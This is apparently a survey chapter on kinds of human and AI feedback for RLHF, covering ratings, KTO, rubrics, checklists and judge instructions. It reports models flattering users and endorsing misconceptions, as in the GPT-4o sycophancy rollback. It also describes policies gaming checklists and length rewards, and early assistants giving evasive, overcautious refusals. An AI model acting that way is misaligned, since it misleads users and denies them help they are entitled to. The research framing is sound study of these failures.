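A single score or choice leaves the judge to decide how much accuracy, clarity and tone should count. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A is friendly and detailed but gives the wrong maximum, while answer B is correct but curt. With per-aspect ratings, the judge scores each quality separately and the team decides how to combine the scores.

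| | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.0 |

A and B have equal averages, but the difference between them matters a great deal to the user. If the team counts truthfulness twice, A falls to 3.6 and B rises to 4.2. If it counts helpfulness twice, A gets 4.2 and B gets 3.8, and training would favour the answer with the wrong dose. Because the team still has the separate ratings, it can change the weights, or reject any answer with a low truthfulness score, without asking the judges again. But once it turns the ratings into a preference pair, the standard loss uses only the final order.

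UltraFeedback contains both overall scores and scores for individual aspects of each response. To compare the two, Ivison and colleagues built one set of preference pairs from the overall scores and another from the plain average of the aspect scores, and ran DPO on each.

| Category | SFT model | Overall score | Average of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
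| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

On average, the per-aspect version gained 4.2 points over the SFT model, only 0.7 more than the 3.5 gained with overall scores, and it was slightly worse than the overall-score version in three of the six categories. A difference this small could come from chance variation between training runs. If the difference is real, it may be because averaging produces fewer ties between answers. The average of four whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 has 17 possible values, whereas a single rating has five.

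Ivison and colleagues also point to HelpSteer, a smaller dataset in which people rated each aspect of an answer separately. Training on its 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from 158,530 pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and annotators. In another test, Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers made little difference, and took this as a sign that per-aspect ratings matter more. However, every version in that test used per-aspect ratings, so the test cannot isolate their effect.

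HelpSteer2 provides some evidence in the other direction. A reward model trained on all five qualities scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, even though Wang and colleagues had searched for the weights for the five qualities that did best on RewardBench. The annotators' written reasons for their choices suggest why equal weights may be a poor default. According to an AI classifier, annotators discussed correctness in 61% of their reasons, length in 24% and complexity in only 8%. A plain average of the five ratings would give complexity as much influence as correctness, and would reward an answer for being longer. When Ivison and colleagues averaged the original HelpSteer ratings, they left out the one for verbosity.

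## Asking for less or more than a comparison

Chatbot users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which costs the developer almost nothing. Annotators can give more detailed feedback by marking the faulty sentence in an answer, correcting it, explaining what is wrong with it, or checking the answer against a list of requirements. This more detailed feedback usually takes more work per answer than a comparison or a rating, so it has to improve the model more to be worth collecting.

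### What a thumbs-up records

A thumbs-up and a choice between two answers each carry at most one bit of information. But in a comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. A user who gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down has normally seen only one answer, and the rating reflects everything about the exchange. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back worn shoes, and the correct answer is no. A judge who sees two polite refusals can pick the clearer one. The customer may well give either refusal a thumbs-down, and training on that rating makes the model less likely to give a correct answer.

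Users also choose whether to click. If 1% of 900 satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of 100 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 9 positive labels and 10 negative ones, even though 90% of users are satisfied with the model. Collecting more clicks would reduce the random error in this ratio but would not correct the bias.

The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both need two answers to the same prompt, so neither can use a single thumb. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, propose a loss that can. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With $r=\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, the loss for one answer is

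$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{for a thumbs-up,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{for a thumbs-down.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and it takes the place of the rejected answer in DPO. Sampling new answers to measure it would be slow, so the method pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If a change makes a good answer more likely but also shifts the policy's other answers, $z_0$ rises too, and the change brings little or no benefit.

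A label that strongly contradicts the policy has almost no effect in KTO but a large effect in DPO. For an answer with a thumbs-up, the gradient of the KTO loss with respect to $\beta(r-z_0)$ has a size of 0.25 when that quantity is 0 and 0.007 when it is −5. In DPO, the gradient grows from 0.5 for a pair with a gap of zero to 0.99 for a pair with a gap of −5. Ignoring such labels helps if the user clicked the wrong button, but it does harm if the label was right and the example was merely hard, a risk that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

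Thumbs data can also be very lopsided. One recommendation is to weight the answers so that all the good ones together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the bad ones. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, each thumbs-up should count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down.

To test KTO, the team split each preference pair into two separate answers, labelling the chosen one good and the rejected one bad. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback.

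| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO, both answers | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

KTO did better than DPO on most of these tests even when it used only one answer to each prompt, and so half the data. DPO barely improved the SFT model here, so a weak baseline may explain part of the gap. In another test, with Llama 7B, KTO outperformed DPO even after the team discarded 90% of the good answers. On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one answer per prompt had a win rate of 63.1% and DPO had 60.0%, but the 90% confidence intervals extend nearly 4 points either way.

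These experiments show that training can work without pairs. But the labels came from existing preference datasets, so the experiments did not test whether clicks from users who chose to respond are as informative as annotators' judgements. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is binary to begin with, and expect DPO to do better on preference data with little noise and few contradictions.

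### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several suspected causes.

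OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

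An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, the candid answer leads by $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.8=0.24$. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.15. If the reference model gives both equally often and $\beta$ is 0.05, this change in weights alone moves the best policy from giving the candid answer about 120 times as often as the flattering one to giving the flattering one about 20 times as often as the candid one.

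In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that each of the changes may have contributed to the failure, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. It also wrote that thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI gave no weights and described no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much thumbs data contributed. A shorter statement from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

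The problem got through several kinds of testing. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

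OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings encourages flattery, and a test that counts them will score flattering models higher. The test and the training signal then share a flaw, which can also happen when GPT-4 both labels the preference data and judges the finished model.

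Expert testers at OpenAI came closest to noticing the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

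### Marking the faulty passage

A developer can't tell from a thumbs-down or a comparison which part of a long answer the user disliked. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the errors in answers to questions based on supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and incorrect or unverifiable facts, and noted whether the answer as a whole left out information.

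They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a given clause or sentence contained one. The team therefore trained one reward model to check each clause for relevance, another to check each sentence for factual errors, and a third to score the whole answer for completeness. The reward at token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\;w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

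where $R_k$ is the reward model for error type $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that it scores. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each reward arrives as soon as its segment ends. If the second of four sentences contains a false date, the factual rewards are +1, −1, +1 and +1, and PPO can connect the penalty with that sentence. With one score for the whole answer, PPO would have to work out the cause from many samples.

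A separate experiment shows how much the timing of the reward can matter. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an existing classifier supplied the reward, either once at the end or after every sentence. If $p_j$ is the classifier's toxicity score after $j$ sentences, the reward for sentence $j$ is $p_{j-1}-p_j$, and the rewards for $n$ sentences add up to $p_0-p_n$. The single reward for the whole text is $1-p_n$, which differs from that sum only by a constant. Yet the average toxicity of the worst of four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with a reward after every sentence.

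The gains were smaller for question answering, where the rewards came from people's marks. The table shows the percentage of text that the team's reward models classified as free of each error.

| Training | Clauses without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.3 | 74.9 |
| RLHF on comparisons | 48.2 | 78.1 |
| RLHF on marked passages | 51.3 | 81.6 |

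Training on marked passages reduced factual errors but did not improve relevance over SFT. Human evaluation on 200 questions showed similar trends. When people judged overall quality, they preferred the model trained on marked passages in 61 cases (30.5%) and the one trained on comparisons in 49 (24.5%), and declared a tie in the rest. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Specific questions made the reward model's task easier. The reward model for completeness ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly, while the one trained on overall preferences ordered 57.2% correctly, not far above guessing. Workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

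However, the separate rewards trade off against each other. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer and the model copied large parts of the source passages. When they doubled its weight from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became about a third shorter and the share of sentences judged factually sound fell from 86% to 76%. A team that uses marked passages has to define the error types for each task and then balance the corresponding rewards.

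### Correcting the answer

An annotator who has found a fault can often fix it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes preference data in which annotators could edit the answer they had chosen. Meta ranked the edited answer above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, which gives up to three ordered pairs. The edited answer can also be better than anything the model sampled, which is valuable if the quality of the preferred answer in a pair matters as much as Pan and colleagues found.

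Edits can also focus training on the fault. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the original and edited answers share their first 200 tokens, the terms for those tokens are identical and cancel in the DPO loss, so the pair trains the policy only on the text from the first change onwards.

Editing can also keep difficult prompts in the data. For its coding data, Meta first kept only answers that an earlier version of Llama 3 had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because this filter removed many of the harder prompts. Meta then revised some answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. It used this data for supervised fine-tuning, but a strict filter could remove hard prompts from preference data in the same way.

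### Explaining the fault in words

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected written criticism from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five people assessed each answer, writing two to ten sentences on how helpful it was and why. The team kept the three assessments that agreed most and passed them to other annotators, who edited the answer to address them. The team left out of the editing any answers that most annotators had found perfect, since there was nothing to fix, or useless, since they needed rewriting from scratch. After cleaning, the dataset contained criticism of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

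Some editors ignored the criticism and changed what they themselves disliked. These edits shortened the answers by an average of 122 characters, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The team suggests that editors had an incentive to delete text because deleting is easier than writing.

The reward-model loss cannot use written criticism, so the team trained two more models, one to criticise answers and one to edit them in response. SFT on the human edits was not enough to train the editing model, which often returned the original answer unchanged. Most of a human edit repeats the original, so a model can reach a low loss on most tokens by copying. To correct this, the team built preference pairs in which the preferred response was a good edit and the rejected one was either an unchanged copy or an edit that did not address the criticism.

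With these two models added to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the system scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek R1 and 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. But it reached this score by writing, criticising and editing several drafts for each prompt, which takes extra computation and does not change the policy that writes the drafts. The result shows that models can learn to give and apply useful criticism, but not that RLHF works better with criticism than with comparisons.

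### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric applies to a prompt, whereas thumbs, marks, edits and written criticism apply to a particular answer. The rubric lists what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and an AI judge can use it to check any answer, including those the policy writes later in training.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in GRPO. If a rubric has $k$ requirements with weights $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

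$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}.$$

The next table simplifies one of their medical rubrics. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Answer A calculates the full requirement and recommends giving all of it at once. Answer B states the safer dose without explanation.

| Requirement | Weight | A | B |
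|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement correctly | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends the smaller, safe first dose | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | no | no |
| Warns about correcting the problem too fast | 0.9 | no | no |

Both answers score $1.0/3.6\approx0.28$, although A is dangerous. Showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 avoids fixed weights, and this method gave the best overall results.

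In one set of experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested the models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's mark | 23.9 |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7 |
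| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2. An AI-written rubric made without a reference scored only 0.3 points higher than the judge with a reference answer. Human-written rubrics cost far more to produce but did no better than AI-written ones based on reference answers. In a separate test, more elaborate rubrics did not always help. Removing the items about common mistakes left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Cutting the rubrics down to essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, and using one generic rubric for all prompts also worked worse than writing a rubric for each prompt.

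HealthBench scores answers with rubrics too, so it may favour models trained with them. Gunjal and colleagues also tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The relative gain from training with rubrics rather than the judge's plain marks was at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to DPO. For each prompt, an AI model was shown several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge then scored two new answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts. For requirements that code can check, such as a keyword that must appear, the team also ran a small program. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and chose the better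 answer in each pair by the weighted average of its scores.

The table compares this with two other ways of labelling pairs from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork is a reward model trained on preference data, and the judge without a checklist is the same 72-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
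| Before DPO | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the same judge with and without checklists. Checklists improved every score by 3.6 to 8.0 points. The title's claim about reward models holds only in part. Checklists did better than the Skywork reward model on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. Skywork was slightly ahead on Arena-Hard and 4.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, which use more general requests.

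Checklists brought little or no gain in some other cases. When the AI model wrote them from the prompt without seeing example answers, the IFEval average was slightly lower than before DPO. When training started from the base model, the model trained by DPO with checklists met all the constraints in 51.7% of FollowBench prompts, compared with 55.8% for plain SFT. The policy also learned to exploit the checklists, sometimes writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The team then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly.

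Rubrics can also work alongside automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study that used checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions. The study found that the combination worked better than either alone. Rubrics can add information even in mathematics, by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

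### Cost and information

A label can carry more information without costing more. Workers in the study by Wu and colleagues took about six minutes per question and earned $1.65, whether they marked errors in one answer or compared four answers in pairs. Four answers can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, so a consistent ranking carries at most $\log_2 75\approx6.2$ bits. An answer with four sentences of two clauses each gets eight relevance labels and four factual ones, which carry up to 12 bits. The marks may therefore hold about twice as much information for the same money. Training on them reduced factual errors, but the difference in overall preference was small, which shows that more information per label does not guarantee a better model.

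Written criticism is harder to justify for RLHF alone. Several people have to write a paragraph about each answer, and someone else has to edit the answer based on their comments before the data works with the usual losses.

The main expense of using checklists is computing. Scoring pairs for 130,000 prompts took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, whereas the DPO run took about three. That is roughly 20 processor-seconds per pair, or about one cent if an hour on one processor costs $2. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about a tenth as much for each GPT-4o preference, but they cite $0.67 for a human one. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. For prompts with many explicit requirements, the improvement is worth a cent per pair. For general chat, an existing reward model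 did at least as well in these tests, and it needs to score each answer only once.

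## Choosing the judges and their instructions

Two teams can ask for the same form of feedback on the same answers and collect different preferences because they hired different judges or gave them different instructions. The reward model is trained to match the judges' preferences, so it learns their habits and any effects of gaps in their instructions, along with the qualities the team wanted.

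### Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the wording of a task can matter. Crowdworkers chatted with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker picked one of two answers and continued the conversation from there. Several comparisons in earlier sections used HH-RLHF, the public version of this data.

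The team collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they did red teaming, trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and picked the more harmful answer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic's red-teaming instruction was to "make the AI behave badly". Training reverses the harmlessness choices, so the answer the worker picked gets the lower reward.

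| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

For a single pair, it should make no difference whether the judge picks the better answer or the worse one, since either choice gives the same order. The choice matters as the conversation continues, because a worker who picks the more helpful answer steers it towards better answers, while a red-teamer steers it towards worse ones. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looks like, because the data showed only what to avoid. The table shows that nearly all the red-teaming answers came from the weakest model, which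 may be another reason.

Asking judges which answer is more harmful also fails to capture differences between harmless answers. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house. One answer says only "I can't answer that." The other explains why it won't help and suggests whom to call if the neighbour may be in danger. Neither is harmful, so a judge who must pick the more harmful one has little basis for choosing, and may pick the longer answer because it discusses the subject. Training would then favour the flat refusal.

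At an earlier stage of Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues believe that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. To score well on red-teaming prompts, a policy only has to recognise a harmful request and decline, which is easier to learn than being helpful. Their policy's harmlessness scores had already reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, but its helpfulness scores had not.

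Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Bai and colleagues also recommend asking red-teamers to pick the best answer instead of the worst. In early trials, however, workers who had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer sometimes got confused and made mistakes. Having one person write the attack and another judge the answers might avoid this.

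Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who evaluated the finished models, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This narrowed the measured difference in harmlessness between the model trained only for helpfulness and the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the instructions affect evaluation results as well as training. *Constitutional AI* attributes the earlier assistant's evasiveness to the original crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. After one objectionable question, that assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

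An instruction also has little effect if judges cannot or do not follow it. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model had the same weakness. In its worst errors on a separate test, it scored a detailed but subtly wrong answer far above an honest admission of ignorance.

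### Different priorities in training and testing

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when judging training data, because deciding when a model should refuse raised difficult questions that the team left for later. In the final evaluation, the labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model was therefore fitted to an order of priorities that the team did not want in the end, and an answer that complied with a harmful request could win the training comparison but lose the final one.

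Vague instructions were another problem. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labellers had to guess too much about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

To test how far the results depended on the individual labellers, OpenAI divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared. But OpenAI had selected all the labellers with the same screening test and given them the same instructions, so the result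 is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of a different population.

### Agreement with the user

Judges also have preferences that nobody asked them to apply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for these preferences in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted which answer the human judge had preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

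Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can enlarge such an effect. If an answer wins 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one, the Bradley-Terry model puts its reward $\ln(0.56/0.44)\approx0.24$ higher. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the best policy would give that answer about 120 times as often as the other.

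Sharma and colleagues then tested the judges on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 (2023) gave a higher score to a well-written answer endorsing the misconception than to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsing answer won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves, so when they chose the endorsing answer, it had probably misled them.

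Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 tailored its feedback more to what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when the team sampled up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, two of the three measured forms of sycophancy decreased. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data cannot be its only source.

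Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguish sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. They had an AI model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable.

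| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Judges in all three datasets preferred agreeable answers. Part of this preference was justified, and its strength varied greatly between datasets. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the role given to the judges explains some of this difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever answer they like,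 while Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. However, the prompts and answers also differed between the datasets, and the researchers did not train a model on any of the datasets in this study.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a lean like this makes the trained model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the reference model agrees. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. It follows from the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective that the best policy agrees with probability

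$$p^*=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $m_1>m_0$. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.1 above every correcting one and $\beta$ is 0.05, so that $m_1/m_0=e^2\approx7.4$. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to 7%. A reference model that rarely endorses the false belief therefore gives some protection against biased preference data.

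If the KL penalty is strong, whether training increases agreement depends on the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers. Under Bradley-Terry, the difference between these averages is the average log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer, so counting how often judges favour agreement is not enough to predict this. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are $(9\times0.41-4.60)/10\approx-0.09$, so correcting answers get the higher average reward even though judges favour agreement in most pairs.

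To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-reward answer from a larger number of samples made the model more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

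Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who writes a prompt judges the answers to it, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt and prefer the answer that repeats it. Anthropic's workers judged answers to their own messages, whereas most of InstructGPT's preference prompts came from customers and went to separate labellers. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, but a team could easily try having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers.

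Some corrections work on the reward instead of the judges. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. On the affected prompts, it subtracts

$$\lambda=\max\!\big(0,\;\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)\big)$$

from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the example above, the penalty is 0.1, exactly the unearned advantage. They did not train a policy with it, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several samples. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

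Sharma and colleagues tested an easier correction. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, then had the Claude 2 reward model score the whole text. The answers selected this way were consistently less sycophantic than those the unmodified reward model selected. On misconceptions, though, they were still much worse than the answers selected by an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. When the unmodified reward model chose from 4,096 samples on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

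### Length and an assertive tone

Length is easier to measure than agreement, and the evidence that training exploits it is stronger. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with the formula

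$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$ and takes no account of what it says.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Votes on a technical forum | AI-generated pairs |
| Average length before → after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
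| Win rate over SFT with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On these tests, a formula that only measures length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The AI judges that decided the win rates may also favor long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave a win rate of 48%, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained on the formula. Some of the extra length was probably useful. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

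Every length correction tested had a drawback. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 to 128 tokens, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, the same change lowered the win rate to 41%. A direct penalty on length often stopped the reward from increasing.

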